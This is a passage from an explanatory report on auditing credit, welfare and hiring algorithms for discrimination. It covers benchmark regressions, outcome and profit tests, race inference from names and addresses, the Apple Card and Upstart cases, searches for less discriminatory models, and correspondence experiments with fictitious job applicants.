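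The EU's AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and welfare. An amendment in force since July 2026 extended it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The European Commission had also proposed relaxing the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the final version kept the stricter wording.

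An organisation that relies on the exception must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict access and reuse, apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It must also record why it needed the data.

The exception lets an organisation use sensitive data it can lawfully obtain, but it does not require anyone to supply that data. It also bars the organisation from passing the data to other parties, which makes independent audits harder. Amsterdam worked with outsiders under similar privacy constraints. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and gave the journalists only the totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and when the city reran parts of its earlier analysis,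 it could not reproduce all of the results.

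## Disparities that risk might justify: testing credit decisions

Credit decisions are easier to audit than Rotterdam's welfare model because lenders record every missed payment, while the journalists who studied the Rotterdam model never learned who had broken the rules. The law also narrows what the auditor has to find out. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), US courts have accepted only creditworthiness, meaning how likely a borrower is to repay, as a justification for unequal lending outcomes.

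An impact ratio ignores risk, so it can't show whether creditworthiness explains a gap.

### Comparing similar applicants

The usual next step is a benchmark test, which compares decisions about people from different groups who are otherwise alike. The auditor runs a regression, a statistical method that estimates how a decision varies with one factor, such as race, while holding constant others, such as credit score, income and savings. If decisions still vary with race after this adjustment, the auditor has grounds to suspect discrimination.

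The result depends on having the right controls. Gaebler and Goel (2024) point out in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that researchers who use benchmark tests generally assume they can see every relevant factor. But a modern lender's model may use thousands of inputs, and an auditor who lacks an important one, such as recent missed payments, may attribute its effect to race. This omitted-variable bias can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it.

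Adding controls can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender charges two percentage points more in a neighbourhood where most of its Black customers live, although people there repay as reliably as anyone else. A regression that controls for neighbourhood will attribute the whole surcharge to neighbourhood rather than race. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, where this control would conceal the method of discrimination.

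The problem is worst for a model that does not use race or sex. If the auditor controls for every input, race should have no remaining effect, since the inputs alone determine the output. Coots and colleagues accept that this result would be correct in a narrow sense. But the model may still overestimate or underestimate the risk of a whole group, and the regression would not detect that.

Even with good controls, an auditor can misjudge whether a gap is due to chance. The standard formula for the margin of error assumes that prices vary randomly around the regression's predictions. But a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price for the same customer, so what looks like random variation is the mismatch between the auditor's simple equation and the company's complicated one. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) derives a corrected formula and applies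 it to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The correction changed the margins of error by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction.

All 34 insurers charged more in minority ZIP codes than in white ones of comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. Huang and Hooker also tested whether factors used to set the premiums were proxies for race, by checking how much a factor's weight changed when they added race to the regression. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers, and the corrected one flagged 16. They present this as an illustration of the method rather than a finding about any insurer, because they had data on ZIP codes and only estimates of residents' race.

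### The Apple Card inquiry

The best-known investigation of a credit algorithm centered on a regression. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

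The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank that issued the card of unlawful discrimination. The regulator's statisticians ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Investigators also read several thousand pages of records and asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. For each decision, the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments.

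Many of the complaints came from a misunderstanding. Couples who shared their finances expected equal limits, but the bank assessed each spouse separately, and their credit histories often differed. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, for example, or one might have several credit cards and the other just one. Customers also could not add a spouse as an authorised user, so both had to apply.

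The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. US law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not low credit limits. The bank had also made customers wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints.

The inquiry is good evidence that the bank did not apply a stricter standard to women than to men with the same credit records, but weaker evidence that the limits were fair relative to risk. The published report does not list the regression's controls or compare how men and women repaid. If women default less often than men with identical records, a model that treats them the same will overestimate the women's risk, and this regression would still show equal treatment.

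### Default rates and the problem of inframarginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happened after the decision. If a lender holds Black applicants to a stricter standard, the ones it approves should default less often than its white borrowers. This is called an outcome test, and an auditor can run it without knowing everything the lender knew.

The simplest version of the outcome test compares default rates among approved borrowers, but these can differ even when a lender holds both groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default perfectly and approves all applicants whose risk is below 10%. Half of group A's approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk. In group B, half have a 6% risk and half have an 8% risk. The expected default rate is then 5% for group A and 7% for group B.

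| Lender's rule | Default rate, group A | Default rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone below 10% risk | 5% | 7% |
| Approve group A below 10%, but group B only below 7% | 5% | 6% |

Under the first rule, the lender holds everyone to the same standard, but an outcome test would suggest that it is lenient with group B. Under the second, the lender is stricter with group B, but that group still defaults more often, so the test would again wrongly suggest leniency.

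This is the problem of inframarginality. The lender's standard affects applicants at the margin, who barely qualify or barely fail, but a default rate averages over everyone approved, including people who were never close to the limit. Comparing the riskiest approved borrowers in each group would reveal the difference, because their risk is 8% in both groups under the first rule, but 8% in one and 6% in the other under the second.

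Lenders' records rarely show which applicants were at the margin. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel developed a method that jointly estimates each group's distribution of risk and the standard applied to that group. They tried it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simple outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory.

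### Comparing profits

Profits are a better outcome test than default rates when a lender sets interest rates according to risk. Suppose a lender wants an 8% return on one-year loans and loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults. It has to charge about 13.7% to borrowers with a 5% risk and 20% to borrowers with a 10% risk. If those risk estimates are right, it earns 8% on both, so two groups with different risks should be equally profitable.

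Suppose the lender estimates one group's risk at 5% when it is really 7%. It charges that group 13.7% interest but earns only 5.7%, so those borrowers got cheaper loans than their risk justified. An unusually high return would mean that a group had paid too much.

A profit test's main flaw is that it leaves out refused applicants. A lender could turn away half of its minority applicants at random and offer the rest fair terms, and its profits would look the same for every group. Inframarginality can also become a problem again if the lender dislikes risk and demands a higher return from riskier borrowers, because a riskier group should then be more profitable even without discrimination.

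A third possible reason for a profit gap is that the lender charges more to people who are less likely to shop around. Coots and colleagues do not treat this as a flaw in the test. Courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms, so the test ought to detect this conduct.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

All these tests require the auditor to know each borrower's group, but US lenders may not collect applicants' race or sex for most loans other than mortgages. Auditors usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black, and a Black person is six times as likely as a white person to live on a particular block. The odds that someone with that surname on that block is Black rather than white are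 0.3 × 6 to 0.7 × 1, or 1.8 to 0.7, which is a probability of 72%.

The auditor can then count the borrower as 72% Black and 28% white in every average, or assign the borrower to the more likely group. Federal regulators have used BISG in their work on lending discrimination.

Errors in these guesses of race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fall behind on payments, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the people an auditor labels Black are really 70% Black and 30% white, and those labelled white are 90% white and 10% Black, the measured rates will be about 57% and 48%, a gap of about 8 points. The method can also overstate the gap, because it is more likely to recognise Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and they may have more trouble repaying than other Black people.

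Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, so they had individual records of race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 on VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on some account over the next four years. The company behind the score had earlier reported no such bias, using the racial make-up of ZIP codes in place of individual race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the discrepancy mainly to the ZIP codes, which indicate a person's race much less accurately than BISG does.

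### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to a large, unnamed US online lending platform. The platform makes unsecured personal loans and fully automates its approval and pricing decisions. It gave the researchers the inputs to its risk model and the monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019. It also supplied BISG estimates of race and estimates of gender based on first names, though it could not infer race for 14.6% of borrowers or gender for 17.0%.

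For each group, the researchers added up all the money lent and repaid each month and calculated the annual rate of return.

| Group | Average interest rate (APR) | Share who defaulted | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
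| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than white borrowers, but the extra interest did not cover the losses from their additional defaults. Women paid almost the same rate as men although they defaulted less often. Relative to risk, the platform's pricing therefore favoured Black borrowers over white borrowers and men over women.

The researchers checked whether differences in risk could explain the gaps and found that they could not. The platform demands higher returns on riskier loans, so this explanation would require Black borrowers and men to be safer than others. They were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's own profit targets for them were among the highest.

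Coots and colleagues also considered whether Black borrowers and men were better at turning down bad offers. Using a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The same gaps appeared. This check is less direct because it predicts profits on loans that people never took out.

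The most likely explanation is that the platform's risk model is miscalibrated, meaning the same score corresponds to different default rates in different groups. The platform would not share its scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. This "blind" model clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. It was well calibrated for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

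The substitute might differ from the real model, but the platform's interest rates offered a second check. Interest rates should rise with the platform's own estimate of risk, so borrowers who paid the same rate should have defaulted equally often. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern by race with credit scores, although many of the late payments they counted were on phone and utility bills, not loans.

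The researchers then trained an "aware" model that also used the estimates of race and gender. It was well calibrated for every group but hardly any better at ranking individual borrowers by risk. The AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The estimates helped mainly by correcting the average prediction for each group.

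With the aware model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, but barely change for women.

A lender could not legally use this model, because US law prohibits basing credit decisions on race or sex. Coots and colleagues describe a conflict between two ideas of fairness: ignoring group membership and charging equally risky people the same price. They suggest that a lender might instead find new inputs that explain the difference, but nobody knows what those inputs would be. When they wrote, the remaining gap might have counted as disparate impact, but the federal rule of July 2026 removed that doctrine from credit regulation, so lenders have less legal reason to look for a solution.

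Someone who cares most about access to credit might not want this error corrected, since fewer Black applicants would then get loans. The scores can also be judged by measures other than calibration. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people had lower credit scores than white people even after adjustment for whether they later fell behind on payments. As with COMPAS, a score can understate a group's average risk and still disadvantage its reliable members.

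The profit gaps are strong evidence about how this platform priced the loans it made, but they can't show whether it wrongly refused anyone. Errors in the estimates of race may also have made the gaps look smaller than they were. Borrowers were repaying these loans during the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' finances more than others. Repeating the study with later loans would show whether the pattern lasts.

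### Mortgage rates when someone else bears the risk

Auditors can control for default risk when they compare some mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy many American mortgages and take on the risk of default. They charge the lender for this according to a schedule based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. If two borrowers fall in the same part of the schedule, default risk should not explain a difference in their interest rates.

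Robert Bartlett, who later worked on the personal-loan audit, used this design in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated the cost at more than $450 million a year. In an earlier version (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), they had estimated it at $765 million a year, with a difference of 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on loans to buy a home, or about $158 in the first year of a $200,000 loan.

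The study avoids the usual weakness of a benchmark test, because the schedule shows which risk factors should affect the price. It is therefore good evidence that risk does not explain the gap, though the rates alone do not show what does. For example, lenders may have charged more where they faced less competition, or to people who compared fewer offers.

Automation did not remove the gap. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at online "fintech" lenders and other lenders, but fintech lenders had smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

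Black borrowers paid more for these mortgages than their risk justified, but less than it justified for the personal loans. Both findings can be true. The mortgage lenders had largely passed on the risk of default, so mistakes in estimating it had little effect on their profits. The personal-loan platform's prices were supposed to cover that risk, but the platform misjudged it.

To examine what might happen if mortgage lenders switched to machine learning, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch. They then simulated how lenders would respond. According to their summary for VoxEU, gaps in interest rates widened among people who got mortgages, but approvals rose for disadvantaged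 groups. Because the study simulates lenders' decisions, it can't show whether any real lender discriminates.

### Thin credit files

A credit score can disadvantage a group simply by containing less information about its members. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk. Group A's members have credit histories long enough for a lender to tell the low-risk applicants from the high-risk ones. Group B's members have histories so short that the lender assigns everyone the group's average risk of 15%. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 10%, it approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

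The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the lender uses the same limit for everyone. A regression that controls for the score would show equal treatment, and a profit test would have no loans to group B to examine. Yet half of group B would have repaid as reliably as the people the lender approved. But poor information does not always hurt a group. With a limit of 20%, the lender would approve all of group B and still only half of group A.

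*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured this problem among US mortgage applicants, using a panel of credit records for 50 million people. Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so the study used whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a car loan or credit card, in the following two years. An earlier version of VantageScore predicted these delinquencies 7% less well, measured by AUC, for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less well for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes.

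They then tested why the score was less accurate for minority applicants. If one formula suited the majority better, separate models for each group should have narrowed the gap, but they made almost no difference. Giving minority applicants more weight in the training data did not help either. Differences in the length of credit files, past defaults and types of account explained roughly half of the gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

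Blattner and Nelson used a model of lenders' decisions to estimate how much the difference in accuracy affects approval rates. To calibrate it, they needed to know how often borrowers at the margin default. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, so they used the loans made then to people who would otherwise have been narrowly rejected. In the model, making scores equally precise for minority and other applicants cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about lenders and borrowers, whereas the difference in accuracy comes directly from the credit records.

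Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding, since a new model can improve predictions for a disadvantaged group without closing the gap with everyone else. But Albanesi and Vamossy conclude that better scoring could make access to credit more equal, while Blattner and Nelson think the data have to change.

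It is also unclear how much thin files matter outside the mortgage market. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, Black Americans had an average of 10 accounts and white Americans had 11. Late payments explained far more of the gap between the two groups' credit scores than the age or type of their first account did.

Extra data about people with short credit histories might help, but only if it predicts repayment. Soon after launching the Apple Card, Goldman Sachs offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let it see their Apple device purchases. Those it approved got limits of up to $2,500. According to the New York regulator, the bank ended the scheme because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

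## Less discriminatory alternatives: whether a fairer model was available

Even if a lender's model predicts default well, another model might have served the lender equally well with a smaller gap between groups. Finding such a less discriminatory alternative is the last step in a disparate impact claim.

Machine learning makes alternatives much easier to find. An employer that wanted to replace a written exam had to design and validate a new one, but a developer can change one setting, retrain the model and compare the results.

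### Equal accuracy, different rejections

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 people in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves 20 men and wrongly refuses 20 women, so it approves 80 men and 40 women. A second model wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly refuses 10 in each group, so it approves 60 men and 60 women. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants and make 20 mistakes of each kind, so they would earn the lender the same profit on loans of equal size. But the impact ratio, here the women's approval rate divided by the men's, is 0.5 for the first model and 1.0 for the second.

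Many models can perform about equally well and still make different predictions about individuals, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparity, there is almost always an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. They don't promise a large improvement, because when a model makes few mistakes, there are few to redistribute.

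*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates how accurate a model must be before that limit applies. If 80% of one group of 500 applicants and 70% of another group of 500 would repay, a perfect model would approve 400 people in the first group and 350 in the second. Closing that gap would take at least 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so accuracy could be no higher than 95%. If the lender's model is less than 95% accurate, some other set of decisions would be more accurate and have no gap, but the lender may not have the information needed to make them.

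In practice, a developer compares the models it can build. Here are four invented ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0% | 0.74 |
| B | 81.9% | 0.86 |
| C | 79.5% | 0.93 |
| D | 80.8% | 0.79 |

On a graph of accuracy against impact ratio, the line is almost flat from A to B and then drops steeply to C, with D below it. A lender could not defend D, because B is both more accurate and less discriminatory. To defend A, it would have to explain why ten fewer mistakes in every 10,000 decisions justify the much larger disparity. B is the easiest to defend. A lender could choose C if it valued the smaller disparity enough to accept 240 more mistakes per 10,000 decisions than with B, but a court would be less likely to require that.

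The line is called a Pareto frontier. Moving along it improves one measure only at the expense of the other.

### How a search works

A typical search has five steps.

1. The developer measures the accuracy and disparity of the current model.
2. It builds alternatives by removing features, changing settings or retraining on different random samples of the data. It can also change the training objective, so that the program minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for the gap between groups.
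3. It tests the alternatives on held-out data and discards those that are not accurate enough.
4. It picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity, after checking that the model doesn't create a new disparity for another group.
5. It tests that model again on fresh data, because the best result out of hundreds is probably partly luck.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search for less discriminatory models on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples and chose the one with the smallest disparity. On new data, the chosen model's disparity fell on average as they trained more models, with no loss of performance.

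A developer also has to decide when to stop searching for a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost. Its method uses the results so far to calculate an upper limit on that benefit, which a company could show to a court.

Hays and colleagues tested retraining on three public datasets, training 5,000 models at a time. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Two typical models would differ much less, because these are the extremes of a very large set. After about 60 models, training another would reduce the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Each model learned from a sample of 3,000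 records. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on the much larger datasets that lenders use to vary less, so retraining alone would help less.

### What lenders do

American lenders have had to avoid discrimination in credit for about 50 years, but their testing for it is confidential. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about this testing. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. The study included no one from smaller lenders, and people may have described their employers' practices too favourably.

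Firms' search methods varied widely. Most interviewees who described a search said their firms mainly used "drop-one" analysis, which removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. One engineer called this an "old school method" that no longer works. Drop-one analysis can miss a disparity that several features produce together, because the remaining features may make up for the one removed. A few firms instead built thousands of models and chose the fairest among those that lost no more than 1% or 2% in performance. One lawyer's firm often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them.

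Firms also differed in how much performance they would give up for a fairer model. Some accepted no loss, and one interviewee described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another interviewee thought this was inconsistent, because the same firms might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. The fair lending team could only advise, and business executives made the final decision.

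Interviewees said that regulators' examinations motivated these searches more than lawsuits did. The EEOC mostly waits for complaints about employers, but financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender's practices without suspecting a violation. Firms documented their searches because examiners expected to see them. Examiners' expectations also limited the searches. One engineer said firms had little interest in testing for traits other than race and sex because regulators were satisfied without it. Some firms put more effort into documents defending a disparity than into reducing it.

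The interviews took place before a federal rule removed disparate impact from credit regulation, so they may describe more testing than lenders do now.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search for a fairer model concerns Upstart, an American company that assesses consumer loans for banks and investors with a machine-learning model whose inputs include applicants' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that using education could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges or colleges serving many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

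The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age, but the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The comparison did not adjust for risk, so the monitor treated the gap as a reason to look for alternatives, not as proof of a violation.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings. The monitor used Upstart's own error score, on which a higher number means worse predictions of repayment. It estimated that the existing model's average score could easily vary by 10 points in either direction on different test data (one standard error). It proposed accepting an alternative if its error was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's. Two alternatives received the most attention.

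| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with a ratio of at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor thought Model 2 was probably a viable alternative but did not recommend Model 4. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which tends to make any model that disagrees with it look worse. The monitor knew this assumption was false, because the existing model appeared to predict too many defaults. Upstart never had to decide on Model 2, because it updated its model before the analysis was finished.

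Upstart later adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including a search for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90. But the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose.

The monitor and Upstart could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five sets of test data, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 505. Upstart would compare the models on each set and reject the alternative because it was worse every time. Upstart argued that investors are very sensitive to accuracy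 and that its business depends on making the best possible predictions.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's range does not measure that directly either, because it shrinks as the number of test sets grows. With the 15 or more test sets that Upstart normally used, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have passed. Some lenders use a more direct standard, which is the loss of performance they already tolerate before rebuilding a model.

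The choice of standard matters because developers tune the existing model for the chosen accuracy measure, so alternatives often do slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that a lender unwilling to accept any loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, and its testing may become "window-dressing". Black, Koepke and colleagues cite the Upstart search as evidence that model multiplicity works in practice. Model 2 supports that claim only if we ignore small losses of accuracy, as their definition of equal performance allows.

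### Who has to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues think the duty to search for a less discriminatory alternative should fall on companies before they use a model, not on the person complaining, because companies have the data and already compare many versions of a model to improve accuracy.

The legal history gives this argument some support. After *Griggs*, some courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described a further step in which the person complaining could show an alternative, but it did not expressly reject the earlier approach. Congress adopted the three-step framework for employment in 1991, but defined the last step by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a decision that had made these claims harder to win. The 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule also call for employers to make a reasonable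 search for alternatives when they validate a test.

Sceptics object that such a search might never end, since another attempt could always find a fairer model. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. They also showed that a company with full information about the applicants could efficiently get very close to it. A duty to search reasonably is therefore more practical than a duty to find the least discriminatory model, and a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose could help define "reasonable".

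If applicants still have to search for a fairer model, they may not need to build a full replacement. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the Pareto frontier for large models from small ones. The method uses a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves as models and datasets grow.

The claimant trains small models with different penalties for disparity, plots the error and selection gap of each, and fits a formula for the frontier, the lowest error achievable at each selection gap. The formula has seven unknown constants, so in principle seven models are enough. In this formula, a larger model or more data lowers the error by the same amount at every level of disparity, so the frontier moves down but keeps its shape. The claimant can then estimate the frontier for models as large as the company's. If the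 company's model lies well above that frontier, a less discriminatory model with the same performance probably exists.

The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and the sizes of the company's model and training dataset. The company would have to disclose all of these except the test data, which both sides should already have. Cen and colleagues call the estimate conservative because small-scale experiments rarely find the best possible models, so the company's true distance from the frontier should be at least as large as estimated.

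The method has so far been tested only on 10,000 synthetic records, using far more than seven models. The predicted curves matched the results fairly well, but several curves fitted the same points, so opposing experts could reach different conclusions. Nobody knows whether a court would accept an estimated curve in place of a working model.

### Whether the improvement lasts

An alternative may look better only because its developer has already seen the data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, and every applicant in a later dataset. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for making decisions. They conclude that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, and be wary of one that is much more complex than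 the original.

Judging a company in hindsight can also be unfair. Suppose two models looked identical during development, the company chose one at random, and later applications showed that the other had a smaller gap. The later data would be a good reason to switch models, but weak evidence that the company did anything wrong when it chose.

The Upstart monitor tested whether an alternative model's loss of accuracy lasted. It trained simplified versions of the existing and alternative models on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better in two of the five parts of that dataset. This suggests that small losses in testing may not matter in use. But the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the later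 loans were not a fully independent test. The published results also do not show whether the reduction in disparity lasted. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the reduction did not last, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

### Using group data in the search

Using group data to change a model, rather than only to measure its disparities, may itself count as disparate treatment. The dispute is about models that use race during development but not when they assess an applicant.

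Many of the lenders in the 2026 interview study avoided the risk by keeping group data away from the people who built models. A separate team tested for disparities, and at some firms the modellers could not see the results. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

Other firms allowed more use of group data. At one, developers used it to score each finished model and guide the search for the next. The firm's lawyers approved because the data did not directly alter a model. Another firm let modellers check for bias with an automatic tool but limited the number of checks, fearing that repeated use would be a "backhanded way" of obtaining the group data.

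The main argument for allowing group data in training is that the finished model still gives two applicants with identical inputs the same result, whatever their race. Critics object that the developer gave some inputs more or less weight because of how they affected a racial group. But a developer who builds thousands of models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap has also let race influence those weights, though less directly. Black and colleagues reject the industry's view that the law bars group data from model development altogether. Several lenders nevertheless kept using weaker methods because regulators had not clearly approved the newer ones.

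## How audits are done, and what each design can detect

The Upstart monitor could retrain the company's model on the company's own loans. Few auditors get that much access, and the kind of discrimination an auditor can detect depends on the access they have.

| Design | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious applicants | A way to apply | Whether a signal such as a name changes the result | Rules that disadvantage a group through real differences, such as career gaps |
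| Automated test accounts | Accounts that pass for real users | Whether a profile setting changes what a user sees | The cause, and what people with real histories see |
| Decision records | Past decisions and each person's group | How results differed among real applicants | People who never applied, and facts nobody recorded |
| The model | Permission to run it or read its code | How each input affects the score | Who applies, and how staff use the scores |
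| The whole process | Records and cooperation at every stage | Where a group drops out | Often the cause, if some steps leave no record |

### Fictitious job applicants

Researchers used to test employers for discrimination by sending pairs of trained actors, one Black and one white, to interviews. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes the weaknesses of this method. No two people are identical, the actors know what the study is about, and the expense limits researchers to a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can skew the result.

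A correspondence experiment replaces the actors with written applications. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented CVs. They usually sent four per advert, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one CV in each pair a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white one, such as Emily Walsh. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference in replies must come from the names.

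Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

These results describe a labour market rather than any particular employer, because one employer's choice among four CVs could be luck. For 83% of the adverts, no applicant got a call. Employers favoured the white names for 8.4% of the adverts and the Black names for 3.5%.

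To identify individual employers that discriminate, Kline, Rose and Walters applied to the same companies many times. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They aimed to send eight applications for each of 125 jobs per company, with each job in a different county.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the 2004 study. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. Applicants also got far more replies overall than in the 2004 study, so a similar gap in percentage points is a smaller proportion of the contact rate.

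The racial gap varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with Black names, using a method that should wrongly include about one company in a list of that length. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

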